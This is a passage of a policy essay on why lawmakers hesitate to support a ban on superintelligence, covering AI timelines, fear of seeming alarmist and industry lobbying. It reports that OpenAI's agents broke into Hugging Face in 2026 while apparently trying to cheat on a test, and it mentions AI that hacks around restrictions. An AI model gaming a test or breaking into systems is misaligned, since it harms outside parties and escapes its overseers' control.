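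The launch of GPT-5 seems to have made a bigger impression on the White House. Many users had expected a leap and got a modest improvement. But as Transformer's *GPT-5’s botched launch has serious consequences* points out, the model was exactly on trend by one of the most closely watched measures of progress. This measure, the time horizon, is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, beyond which a model fails more often than it succeeds. Transformer worried that the launch would give people like Sacks "a false sense of security". The trend did overstate how useful the models were. Transformer also reported a caveat from METR, the non-profit that produces the measure, that AI agents in early 2025 often wrote code that worked but that nobody could use as it was, because of poor testing or formatting.

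Many doubters also suspect that companies exaggerate the danger to sell their products. Townhall's *Bernie Sanders’ War on Big Tech Just Became Their Perfect Ad Campaign* (2026), a conservative opinion piece, argues that a technology said to threaten civilisation also sounds powerful enough to transform a buyer's business. It says that Sanders fell for this marketing and that autonomous AI is "decades away". From the left, the AI Now Institute, which studies the industry's power, argues that talk of a race to AGI gives governments an excuse to ignore the harm that AI already does. In November 2025, Sacks instead blamed the public's distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" financed by a few billionaires, according to Fortune (2025).

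Executives have a motive to exaggerate, so officials are right to want evidence from someone else. But that motive does not prove their claims false. Explaining the warnings as a sales tactic is also hard to reconcile with the claim that they come from a network of outside donors, who have no models to sell.

### What has changed since 2025

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, examined whether AI was speeding up the development of AI at the company. Over 11 weeks, METR's researchers interviewed about 15 employees and studied performance data on released and unreleased models. They estimated that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast as before, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*. They were confident that faster growth in computing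 power was not the cause, and they tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI itself. If both figures are right, the models would have improved only about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help.

The estimate is rough. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the researchers analyse the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if they include other companies' models. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to messier work. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

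Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when it invited METR in, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), and a reader who suspects hype could cite that timing. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could have helped other developers go faster. But METR's team had not expected to find much acceleration, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, so confirmation bias is a less likely explanation for their finding.

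The idea that GPT-5 marked the start of a stall has proved wrong. Sacks was right that no company has left its competitors behind. But he also thought that models were not improving themselves, and at Anthropic they now seem to do a good part of the work of improving models, under human direction.

The agent incidents of 2026 weaken another of Sacks's arguments. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, they were apparently trying to cheat on a test. Sacks could say that the objective still came from humans, since the developers set the test, but the agents chose the means themselves, and a victim would care more about the means. In September, Townhall denied that today's systems are autonomous agents and cited Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, among those who see the warnings as marketing. Delangue may be right about the marketing, but the break-in is still evidence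 against Townhall's denial.

METR found that AI working without human help cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training a model. Nobody has shown that faster progress on well-defined tasks leads to a system that exceeds humans at nearly everything. Marcus could still be right that building such a system requires new methods, although AI might help researchers find them.

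Mowshowitz thinks that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He accepts that the estimates could be wrong or that progress could meet a bottleneck, though METR found no convincing evidence of a major one in the coming year. Recursive self-improvement could also stall before it produces superintelligence. An official can therefore still doubt that superintelligence is near, but can no longer be sure that it is far off.

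### Waiting for evidence

According to Giella, Sanders admits that the experts' fears may prove "misplaced" but would "rather be safe than sorry". On its own, that principle would justify banning anything that enough experts feared. The alternative is to wait until the danger is clearer, which is roughly what the British government meant in January when it promised to "remain vigilant".

Waiting to ban superintelligence works if the first evidence that would persuade a legislature appears early enough for it to pass a ban in time. Governments have taken anywhere from days to years to respond to past dangers.

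| Response | Measured from | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Britain's Coronavirus Act | Introduction of the bill to royal assent, March 2020 | 6 days |
| USA PATRIOT Act | Attacks of 11 September 2001 to signature | 45 days |
| US Department of Homeland Security | Attacks of 11 September 2001 to opening, March 2003 | About 18 months |
| EU AI Act | Proposal in 2021 to entry into force in 2024 | Over 3 years |
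| Montreal Protocol | Report of the ozone hole in 1985 to entry into force in 1989 | Over 3½ years |
| US-Soviet missile treaty | Start of talks in 1981 to entry into force in 1988 | 6½ years |

The two emergency laws passed quickly because hardly anyone disputed the emergency, and because they mostly gave new powers to existing bodies. The Sanders and Casar bill would create a department, so the creation of the Department of Homeland Security is a closer comparison. A worldwide ban would need a treaty. If Marcus is right, there is time for an emergency law, a new department and a treaty. If Mowshowitz's extrapolation is right, there is time for an emergency law, but probably not for a new department and certainly not for a treaty negotiated at the usual speed.

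Suppose an official doesn't know which of them is right and thinks the warning time is equally likely to be anything from zero to five years. A response that takes 18 months would come too late 30% of the time, and one that takes four years would come too late 80% of the time. If the government prepared in advance and could act within six months, it would be too late only 10% of the time. The range is invented, but the example shows that waiting is much safer for a government that has already done the time-consuming preparation.

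Someone who wants to wait therefore has a reason to support registers of chips, trained inspectors and emergency powers now. The AI Kill Switch Act, which a Democrat and a Republican introduced on 23 July, is an example. Its Democratic sponsor, Rep. Ted Lieu, wanted the government to have "clear authority and process to shut down rogue AI models" (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue*, 2026). The British government rejected Sobel's similar amendment, which is harder to reconcile with a policy of waiting, because such powers would let ministers wait more safely.

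Legislators who are waiting for evidence that superintelligence is near may also not see it when it exists. According to Mowshowitz, someone who looked only at released models could argue that progress had not sped up, apart from one jump with Anthropic's Mythos model. The acceleration became clear only when METR added unreleased models, which legislators do not see. If Anthropic had refused access, Congress would know much less. Its agreement does not oblige the next company to do the same, so compulsory disclosure would help more than vigilance.

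It would also help if governments said in advance what evidence would change their minds. The British government named none in its January answer. Without a threshold, officials can treat every new result as interesting but insufficient. Anthropic has a threshold in its safety policy, which refers to a "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks the company has already crossed it, while McCandlish promised a separate report on where Anthropic stood. People can evidently still disagree about whether a written threshold has been met, but they are at least arguing about the same thing.

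A deeper disagreement is over who should have to produce the evidence. If officials wait for proof of danger, companies can continue in the meantime. OpenAI has described a different arrangement, in which limits on AI's intelligence would rise gradually as safety techniques improve, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. Work would stop at each limit until somebody had evidence of safety. If this arrangement were law and the evidence never came, the result would be the same as a permanent ban.

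### If it is far off, why race?

Doubt that superintelligence is near is hard to reconcile with the argument that a ban would let China win the race to build it. If superintelligence is decades away, China is not about to build it, and America loses little by promising not to. If it is near enough for China to win soon, the danger of losing control of it is near as well. An official can oppose a ban in either case, but cannot consistently argue both that superintelligence is too distant to worry about and that China may soon build it.

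Sacks may seem to have done this, but his statements can be reconciled. He called AGI overhyped in August 2025, and in January 2026 he warned that pessimism could make America lose the AI race, Fortune (2026) reports. In his August post, he welcomed five strong American companies and said he wanted more of them to release open models, as Chinese companies do. That is a race for customers and influence, which matters even if nobody ever builds superintelligence. But to be consistent, he cannot also claim that the winner will gain decisive power over everyone else. That claim is about superintelligence, and without it the case for accepting a serious risk of catastrophe is much weaker.

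The doubters' best argument is that a ban would do a lot of harm now if it also covered useful systems. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues this from the text of the American bill. The bill defines a precursor characteristic as any that "could lead to" superintelligence, and lists six. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of them. The first is the capacity to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it. Lawyers could argue over whether the doubling at Anthropic counts as "greatly", but the bill bans automation without that qualification.

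The sponsors' own statements support Reason's point. When they announced the bill, they said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get around restrictions to hack into computers. Both abilities are on the list, so by their account existing models would be illegal under the bill. The criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. A company that thought superintelligence was 30 years away would still have to stop work on its current products or risk prison for its staff.

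Sanders and Casar might answer that the bill is meant to cover today's most advanced systems, because a ban that applied only to superintelligence would come too late. The position is coherent, but it depends on superintelligence being fairly near, so it gives people who doubt that no reason to accept restrictions on today's systems.

A narrower law might win over legislators who doubt that superintelligence is near. In November Casar told the podcast *Machine Gods* that a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement should be a priority for the new Congress and might win some Republican votes. If the bill applied only to AI that builds better AI without human input, it would leave current products alone, and a legislator who thinks such systems are decades away would give up almost nothing by voting for it. But when the interviewer asked how the ban would work, Casar referred to the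 existing bill, which uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and never defines it. Reason's objection will apply to the skinny bill too unless he writes a better definition.

### From AGI to "Super Intelligence"

By spring 2026, Washington was taking advanced AI more seriously. Members at the April roundtable were worried about Mythos, which Anthropic had held back from general release because of its hacking ability. In May, Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, wrote to senior officials about the "novel security threats" from advanced AI (Office of Sen. Jim Banks, *Senator Banks calls for strong AI oversight*, 2026). Trump's June executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), acknowledged "new national security considerations" that required federal agencies to work together. It also repeated the administration's refusal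 to stifle innovation with burdensome regulation.

Trump then adopted the term "superintelligence", which his advisers had associated with doomers. On 4 October he announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to ensure that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", as Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports. By early November he had declared himself "100 percent in favor of Super Intelligence", according to RadarOnline's *Donald Trump Declares He's '100 Percent in Favor of Super Intelligence'* (2026).

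This apparent reversal was probably not a forecast, because Trump uses the term for AI in general. In the November post, he promised to work with states that wanted to get rich "by having them", which makes sense only if he meant data centres. Later that month he said the chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock market, would soon make the term mandatory, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Derided as 'Delusional' Over 'Super Intelligence' Mandate Threat*. A White House spokesperson said the name reflects the technology's "full promise and opportunities". These statements don't show whether or when the administration expects AI to surpass humans.

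The administration has changed how it talks about AGI more than it has changed its position on a ban. In 2025 its advisers said that AGI was too distant to worry about. In 2026 the president said that America must win superintelligence. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, reports that in August Sacks mocked a proposal from Amodei as a "DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences. That objection is to bureaucracy, and it would apply whether AGI was two years away or fifty. The White House's opposition to a ban therefore probably did not depend on the belief that AGI was distant. Legislators who have said nothing about timing may be different.

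The new vocabulary could also make a ban harder to pass. A voter who hears the president use "Super Intelligence" for chatbots and data centres could easily think a ban on superintelligence would ban both, even though a court would use the definition in the bill, whatever federal agencies call their software.

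## Fear of appearing alarmist

Some legislators may think superintelligence is near and dangerous but say nothing, because anyone who warns that a computer program could kill everybody risks sounding ridiculous. Officials never give this reason in a debate, so most of the evidence is indirect.

### Why a warning earns little credit

A lawmaker who warns of human extinction may immediately face jokes and hostile headlines. Any credit comes later and depends on whether the danger is real and whether the government acts on it.

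| | Government acts | Government does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Danger is real | No catastrophe, so the warning looks exaggerated | Catastrophe, with perhaps nobody left to give credit |
| Danger is not real | No catastrophe, and the law looks wasteful | No catastrophe, and the warning looks foolish |

In three of these cases, voters see that nothing happened. The lawmaker also bears the ridicule alone but shares the benefit of preventing a catastrophe with everyone, including colleagues who kept quiet.

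Y2K is a familiar example. In the late 1990s programmers repaired software that stored years as two digits, and very little failed on 1 January 2000. The libertarian Cato Institute's *No, Senator Sanders, There’s Not an AI National Emergency* lists Y2K among past technology scares. That label may be fair, since countries that had spent little on repairs also had few failures, but successful repairs would have had the same result. Cato's other recent example, GPT-2, is stronger. OpenAI held back the language model in 2019 for fear of misuse, then released it in full later that year, and no disaster followed.

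The table leaves out accidents that people survive. Such an accident can show that a warning was right while there is still time to act. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was arguably one.

### Laughter and labels

On 30 March 2023, just after scientists and executives called for a six-month pause, a reporter asked President Biden's press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, whether the administration would regulate AI. She pointed to its blueprint for an AI bill of rights. The reporter then quoted an expert at MIRI, who had written that without an indefinite pause "literally everyone on Earth will die", and asked whether she agreed that this did not sound good. The American Presidency Project's transcript records laughter. "It sounds crazy," the reporter said. "But is it?" Jean-Pierre said that the administration was taking AI very seriously and thanked him for the drama. She referred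 to a "comprehensive process" five times during the exchange. The next reporter apologised for raising "a little more serious topic", the detention of an American journalist in Russia.

The exchange suggests what reaction a politician could expect for raising the claim, since even the reporter asking about it felt he had to concede that it sounded crazy. It is weak evidence of what anyone in the room believed, because the reporter had phrased his question as a joke and Jean-Pierre was partly laughing at his delivery.

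In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. That October Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, quoted the statement in a speech, but added that he did not want to be alarmist.

People in Washington who warn about superintelligence are usually called "doomers". In 2025 the trade publication CIO Dive quoted David Sacks as saying that a "doomer cult, or mentality" had captured many people's minds. His evidence was that state legislatures were considering 1,000 bills on AI, though almost certainly not all of them were about extinction. A legislator who only wants companies to report accidents may therefore be grouped with people who expect the end of the world.

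By September 2026, a Republican who repeated warnings about AI risked looking disloyal as well as foolish. *Democratic leaders panic and GOP divides as AI fears spread* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that Trump blamed the backlash against AI on a Chinese "conspiracy". The Defense Department posted a graphic in which it promised "Americanism, not effective altruism". Effective altruism is a philanthropic movement that funds much of the research on AI risk.

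In his Senate speech of 2 December 2026, Sanders said, "I understand that some people will call me an alarmist" (Giella). He told senators that he was neither an expert nor a Luddite, and quoted Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20% chance of human extinction within a few decades (Hindustan Times, *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'*). He countered that critics who call him alarmist are asking the public to trust "the decency, the honesty" of the billionaires who own the AI companies (Common Dreams).

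His comparisons were less successful. He said that the authorities would investigate a toy that had injured children and close a restaurant that had made its customers sick. Those harms had already happened, whereas extinction is a forecast. New medicines would have been a better comparison, because their makers must provide evidence of safety before selling them.

Sanders had been more cautious a year earlier. Bowden's *Bernie Sanders calls for pause in AI development* describes a CNN interview in which he talked mostly about jobs and went no further than calling the science-fiction fear of AI "not quite so outrageous". Ridicule is also less of a risk for him than for most politicians, since he won a six-year term in 2024, at the age of 83, after a career of holding positions that his colleagues considered extreme.

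### What ControlAI learned from briefing lawmakers

The most direct evidence about other lawmakers comes from ControlAI, the campaign group behind Sobel's bill. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez (2025) describes meetings she and her colleagues held with more than 70 British parliamentarians between late 2024 and mid-May 2025. Just over a third were MPs, a similar share were peers, and the rest sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

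About 80 to 85% of them were only somewhat familiar with AI. Most had done little more than ask a chatbot for help with simple tasks, such as writing a speech. One staffer told her that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones!" An MP typically has three to five staff, many of whom deal mainly with constituents' problems, and some peers have no staff. One parliamentarian assumed that if a company's project posed an unacceptable risk, its board would stop it.

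Congress may not be much better informed. García Martínez quotes an advocate who writes as Mass_Driver in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. In February 2025, the advocate met a representative who did not know that people cannot simply read how a language model works. Two months later, the director of a member's district office asked him for material explaining what a data center is.

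After each briefing, ControlAI asked the lawmaker to support a public statement. The statement says that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security, and that Britain should introduce the binding regulation it has promised. When ControlAI first showed the text to some MPs and staffers, they all said that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction", but one in three of the lawmakers it briefed did sign.

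The mistaken prediction may be more revealing than the signatures, because it shows that the MPs and staffers underestimated how much support others in Parliament would give. If such mistakes are common, some lawmakers stay silent for fear of ridicule that their colleagues would not inflict.

However, ignorance is a simpler explanation for much of the silence, since someone who has never heard an argument cannot be hiding agreement with it. The briefings informed lawmakers, but also showed them that respected people had already spoken out. It is therefore unclear from the signatures whether lawmakers had been silent because they lacked information or because they feared appearing alarmist without others' support. ControlAI could find out by giving two groups the same briefing and showing only one of them the names of colleagues who had signed.

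### How much the signatures prove

Between September 2024 and February 2026, García Martínez held 140 introductory briefings, 126 of them with parliamentarians in person, and more than 100 parliamentarians signed the statement. By 5 May 2026, 125 had signed. Andrea (2026), also of ControlAI, says about half of the British lawmakers the group briefs go on to support the campaign.

These figures come from an organisation that wants donors to fund more briefings. lgonza and a co-author assessed them in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum and called the campaign one of the fastest they had found in recent British politics. The two belong to a volunteer group that some ControlAI staff helped to found, and ControlAI commented on their draft. They disclose both facts and invite criticism.

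The comparison somewhat favours ControlAI because it counts peers and members of the devolved legislatures alongside MPs. Of the 125 signatories, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, so about 46 were MPs.

| Campaign | MPs | Time | MPs a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI's statement | About 46 | 16 months | 35 |
| Zero Hour, for a climate and nature bill | 192 | About 5½ years | 35 |
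| People's Pledge, for a referendum on EU membership | 87 | About 12 months | 87 |

ControlAI has recruited MPs at the same pace as Zero Hour and less than half as fast as the People's Pledge. It had a harder start than either, with no contacts in Parliament and a subject few people had heard of. When it began, Rep. Ted Lieu was the only sitting legislator anywhere who had signed a statement on extinction from AI. Matching Zero Hour's pace despite that start is impressive and hard to reconcile with the idea that the word "extinction" frightens nearly everyone away.

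Selection is a more serious problem. García Martínez found that politicians are too polite to call a briefing stupid, so she judged the meetings by signatures instead of compliments. But a politician who thinks the whole subject is stupid can ignore the invitation. If ControlAI had to approach 400 people to get 140 meetings, and half of those it met signed, then 17.5% of the people it approached signed. ControlAI's published results do not include the number who declined.

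Signing the statement also commits a legislator to much less than a vote would. The statement reports what scientists and executives have said about extinction, so signatories do not have to say they are right, and it does not mention a ban. Labour MPs can sign it to remind ministers of their own party's manifesto.

Even so, many supporters may be willing to go further. More than 70 MPs and peers signed the letter asking Burnham to back a ban. Only 93 of the statement's supporters sat at Westminster, so the stronger request seems to have reduced support there by about a quarter at most, though the two lists may contain different people.

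ControlAI's briefings are much weaker evidence about Congress than about Parliament. ControlAI says that it has briefed more than 100 members of Congress and staff combined since mid-2025. lgonza and the co-author report that over about nine months ControlAI met 18 members, roughly 3% of Congress, and staff from more than 90 offices. Neither source reports how many members then took a public position.

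### How silence can last when many agree

In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter showed that a group's actions can be a poor guide to what its members want. In his model, each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will. His best-known example was a riot, but the model also fits public warnings.

Suppose ten lawmakers privately agree that superintelligence is dangerous, but each will say so publicly only after a certain number of the others have. If these thresholds run from 0 to 9, with one lawmaker at each, the lawmaker with a threshold of 0 speaks first. The one with a threshold of 1 then speaks, followed by the one with a threshold of 2, and so on until all ten have spoken.

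If the second lawmaker's threshold rises from 1 to 2, the first still speaks, but nobody follows because everyone else is waiting for at least two colleagues to speak. The average threshold has risen only from 4.5 to 4.6, yet nine lawmakers who would have spoken stay silent. Someone judging by speeches would think the two groups held completely different opinions.

A small change can also end the silence. All ten lawmakers would speak if each needed one fewer colleague to go first, or if any one of the nine stopped worrying about ridicule.

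ControlAI's experience partly fits this. García Martínez says the first supporters were the hardest to recruit because they saw more risk in taking a stance. After 40 or 50 had signed, recruitment became easier, and supporters began introducing their colleagues. Some lawmakers signed without a briefing. By May 2026, ControlAI had held just over 160 meetings, and about 48.5% of the politicians it met who were not already supporters went on to sign. That accounts for roughly 80 of the 125 signatures, so about 45 people must have signed without being persuaded in a meeting. Emails from constituents explain perhaps 5 to 10 of those.

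Yet the pace of signing slowed. The campaign passed 100 signatures in December 2025, about a year after it started, at an average of about eight a month. Over the next five months it gained about five a month. Perhaps most of those willing to sign had already done so, or perhaps ControlAI was putting its effort into Sobel's kill switch amendment. García Martínez's claim in early 2026 that the message was "spreading faster and faster" does not seem to hold for signatures.

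The model also gives every speaker equal influence, which is unrealistic in a legislature divided by party. A Republican may be less willing to speak after Sanders has, because the warning now sounds like a left-wing cause. A speech by a Republican leader might do more to overcome that reluctance than 20 speeches by Democrats.

The model can explain why people who agree stay silent, but it can't show that they do agree. Eight lawmakers who thought the danger imaginary would be just as quiet as eight who were waiting for others to join them. The Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s going to be fine’* (2026) provides a little evidence of private views inside the administration. A senior industry source told the newspaper that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was among the presidential advisers most worried about an unchecked "intelligence explosion", a runaway growth in AI's abilities. Bessent's public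 remarks on the China talks have been much milder. But the account of his private worry comes from one anonymous source, in an industry that wants to influence the government.

### Whether 2026 made it easier to speak

In September 2026 a reporter asked Trump whether he had "any concerns about AI leading to human extinction". Reporters had laughed at a similar question in 2023. Sanger and Volz report in *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers* that Trump said he had no concerns and then talked about China. This time his answer, rather than the question, caused the embarrassment. The Los Angeles Times reported an outcry, and anxiety that the president might not understand how urgent the threat was.

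The summer's incidents had given politicians something concrete to talk about, and the warnings from experts and companies let them do so with less risk of appearing alarmist. More than 1,300 computer scientists had called on the industry to slow down and on the government to step in. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, had resigned with a public warning that spread widely. Within days, Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk had all called for slower development.

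García Martínez had already found that such names make parliamentarians more likely to listen. A campaigner who says that AI could cause extinction is likely to be asked how, so it helps to first show a list of Nobel laureates and company heads who have said so. When parliamentarians suspect hype, she points to Hinton, who left Google to speak freely, and to employees who were willing to give up millions of dollars in shares to do the same.

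Some prominent politicians have warned about AI, but they may have had less reason to fear appearing alarmist. The Los Angeles Times reported that Barack Obama and Hillary Clinton, who no longer run for office, urged Democrats to treat AI as an acute national security crisis. It also reported that John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, was working with Democrats on a bill against AI's most catastrophic risks. The example it gives of his concerns is biological weapons, a danger that officials have discussed for decades without being ridiculed.

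Sanger and Volz saw "almost no substantive response" in Washington in mid-September. Sacks accepted the warnings without conceding that the government should act. He said that if the companies' unreleased models were frightening enough to justify slowing down, he supported their decision to be responsible.

Axios described Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, and few have followed him. Burnham has warned about self-improving AI but rejected a ban. The incidents and company warnings seem to have made it much safer for politicians to describe the danger. They have done less to make it safe to propose a ban, which can still sound extreme to people who accept that the danger exists.

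### Reticence as sound judgement

Lawmakers may instead be silent because they have judged the evidence to be weak. Sanger and Volz note that many computer scientists think the warnings are overinflated. A lawmaker who knows little about AI and has just spent 45 minutes with campaigners has good reason not to repeat their conclusions in public. About half of the politicians ControlAI briefed did not sign, and they may have been more careful than those who did.

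The Cato Institute argues that declaring an emergency now could be a "boy who cried wolf" moment, leaving people less ready to respond to a real emergency, such as a widespread cyberattack. It adds that making technology wait for government approval rules out the best outcomes along with the worst.

How much credibility a speaker loses over a false alarm depends on what they claimed. Sanders allowed that his critics might be right, so he can keep his credibility if AI turns out well. Amodei took a bigger risk in September when he worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet. If nothing of the kind happens by the autumn of 2027, opponents will quote the warning back to him, even though he said only that a swarm could be capable of it.

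A lawmaker who has judged the evidence weak can say so and explain why, or ask for hearings, with little risk of looking alarmist. One who avoids the subject altogether is more likely to be embarrassed or uninterested than carefully sceptical.

Peers never face an election, so if fear of voters kept parliamentarians quiet, peers should sign much more readily than MPs. Up to February 2026, García Martínez held about 59 introductory briefings with MPs or their staff and 49 with peers or theirs. By May, about 46 MPs and 46 peers had signed. Peers were therefore only slightly more willing, which suggests that voters' ridicule was not the main obstacle. Peers could still be afraid of looking foolish to colleagues and newspapers.

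A similar test will come in January 2027, when the members of Congress who retired or lost their seats in the American midterms leave office. If many of them then start to warn about superintelligence, fear probably kept them quiet in office, whereas continued silence would probably mean they were never very worried.

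## Lobbying by technology companies

Lawmakers who are unsure what to think about superintelligence usually ask someone for advice, and technology companies pay several hundred lobbyists to be available to give it. Sanders blames their influence, along with campaign money, for Congress's reluctance to act. The companies have had some success against state laws on AI safety, but they have repeatedly failed to get the federal law that many of them wanted most.

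### What lobbyists do for a busy office

A member of the House may employ at most 18 permanent staff, and many of them work in the district on constituents' problems. The aide who handles technology often handles several other subjects. Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) cites a count of at least 99 bills on AI in the current Congress, far more than such an aide can study closely. A lobbyist can explain what a bill would do, suggest questions for a hearing and find an engineer to answer the difficult ones. This information can be accurate but misleading, for instance if it covers the cost of complying with a safety rule but omits the harm an accident could cause.

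Lobbyists also draft amendments and sometimes whole bills. This saves an office weeks of work, but the debate then starts from the lobbyist's wording. Supporters of a ban do this too. ControlAI, for example, drafted Sobel's bill.

A member of Congress may care little about a company in San Francisco but a lot about a hospital or builder in their own state or district, so lobbyists ask local employers to make their case. According to *Generative Influence*, a report by the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which represents businesses of every kind, had 91 AI lobbyists in 2025, more than any other organisation. Microsoft had 63 and Meta had 55.

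Finally, lobbying firms offer jobs to legislators and their aides. Bloomberg Government reports that Tony Samp, the founding director of the Senate AI Caucus, went on to head the AI policy practice at DLA Piper, a law firm whose clients include OpenAI. Richard Burr, a former chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, works there too. Clients seem to pay partly for connections. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) found that lobbyists who had once worked for a senator lost about 24% of their revenue when that senator left office. An aide who hopes for such a job might avoid annoying a future employer, though this is hard to prove in any particular case.

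### What the companies spend

Companies disclose their federal lobbying every quarter. Meta spent more than any other big technology firm in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). The table also uses figures for Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI from *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (Infobae, 2026), and for Google and Microsoft from *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (Axios, 2026).

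| Company | Quarter of 2026 | Federal lobbying |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Third | $5.9 million |
| Google | Second | $3.57 million |
| Microsoft | Second | $2.69 million |
| Nvidia | Third | $2.15 million |
| Anthropic | Third | $2.11 million |
| OpenAI | Third | $1.53 million |

Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with many AI investments, spent $120,000 on lobbying in the third quarter of 2023, when it first registered, according to Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023). Its quarterly spending appears to have passed $1 million by autumn 2025.

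Researchers who add up the filings in different ways get different totals. Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) gives $5.3 million for Google's parent company, Alphabet, in the second quarter, a figure that may include subsidiaries other than Google. The Project On Government Oversight says that Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI spent about $7.5 million together in the third quarter, but their own filings add up to $5.79 million. Infobae attributes the gap to the companies' different accounting methods, but these cannot fully explain it, because they do not change the sum of the figures the companies report. The larger total may also include filings by outside lobbying firms, which would count some of the money twice.

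The growth in technology companies' lobbying is clearer than the total amount they spend. Issue One notes that Anthropic, Nvidia and OpenAI had no federal lobbyists four years ago. The Project On Government Oversight calculates that their combined lobbying spending in the third quarter of 2026 was 61% higher than a year earlier.

Issue One also counted 324 lobbyists who worked for the six companies in the table during the second quarter. Moore (2026) reports a much larger figure from Public Citizen, which found that 3,570 people, 26% of all federal lobbyists, worked on AI issues in 2025. That figure includes anyone whose disclosures mentioned artificial intelligence, autonomous vehicles or data centers, so it could include a hospital chain's lobbyist who had one conversation about medical software.

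Lobbying disclosures list the topics a company raised and the parts of government it contacted. They do not show whether the company supported or opposed a measure, or whether the lobbying worked, according to Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026). Anthropic, for example, listed Trump's order renaming AI "superintelligence", but the filing does not show what the company said about the name.

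Federal lobbying disclosures omit several other kinds of influence. An executive who calls the president a few times does not have to register as a lobbyist, because the law covers only people who spend at least a fifth of their working time for a client on lobbying. Companies do not have to itemise grants to think tanks or universities. States keep separate records of lobbying at the state level, although Nvidia's federal reports use a tax-code method that can include some of it.

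Britain requires even less disclosure. Its statutory register covers consultants who lobby ministers and the most senior civil servants for clients, but not a company's own employees, and it does not require anyone to report spending. Nobody can therefore produce a similar table for Britain.

### Two state bills and two governors

The first big American contest over laws on catastrophic AI risk was about California's SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 operations. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, hire outside auditors, and be able to shut a model down completely. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similarly severe harm.

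OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for changes and got several. The legislature dropped a proposed state agency for frontier models and limited the attorney general's power to sue before harm occurred. Anthropic then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, and Elon Musk, who owns a rival company, supported it.

The bill passed both chambers by about three to one, but Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a system was used in risky settings. Less than two weeks earlier, he had said publicly that he worried about a "chilling effect" on AI development.

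Lobbying probably contributed to the veto, but it is hard to say how much. Newsom also heard objections from prominent academics and from Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, while more than 100 employees of AI companies urged him to sign. He later approved weaker laws. In 2025 he signed SB 53, which required large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. In 2026 he signed two bills on independent safety assessments and a register of AI auditors, but neither contains SB 1047's shutdown requirement, according to LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*.

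New York's RAISE Act survived, with substantial changes. According to *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025), the bill that reached Governor Kathy Hochul would have required safety plans and incident reports and prohibited the release of "high-risk models". Leading the Future, an industry super PAC, called the bill an example of a patchwork of state laws that would slow America down and help China.

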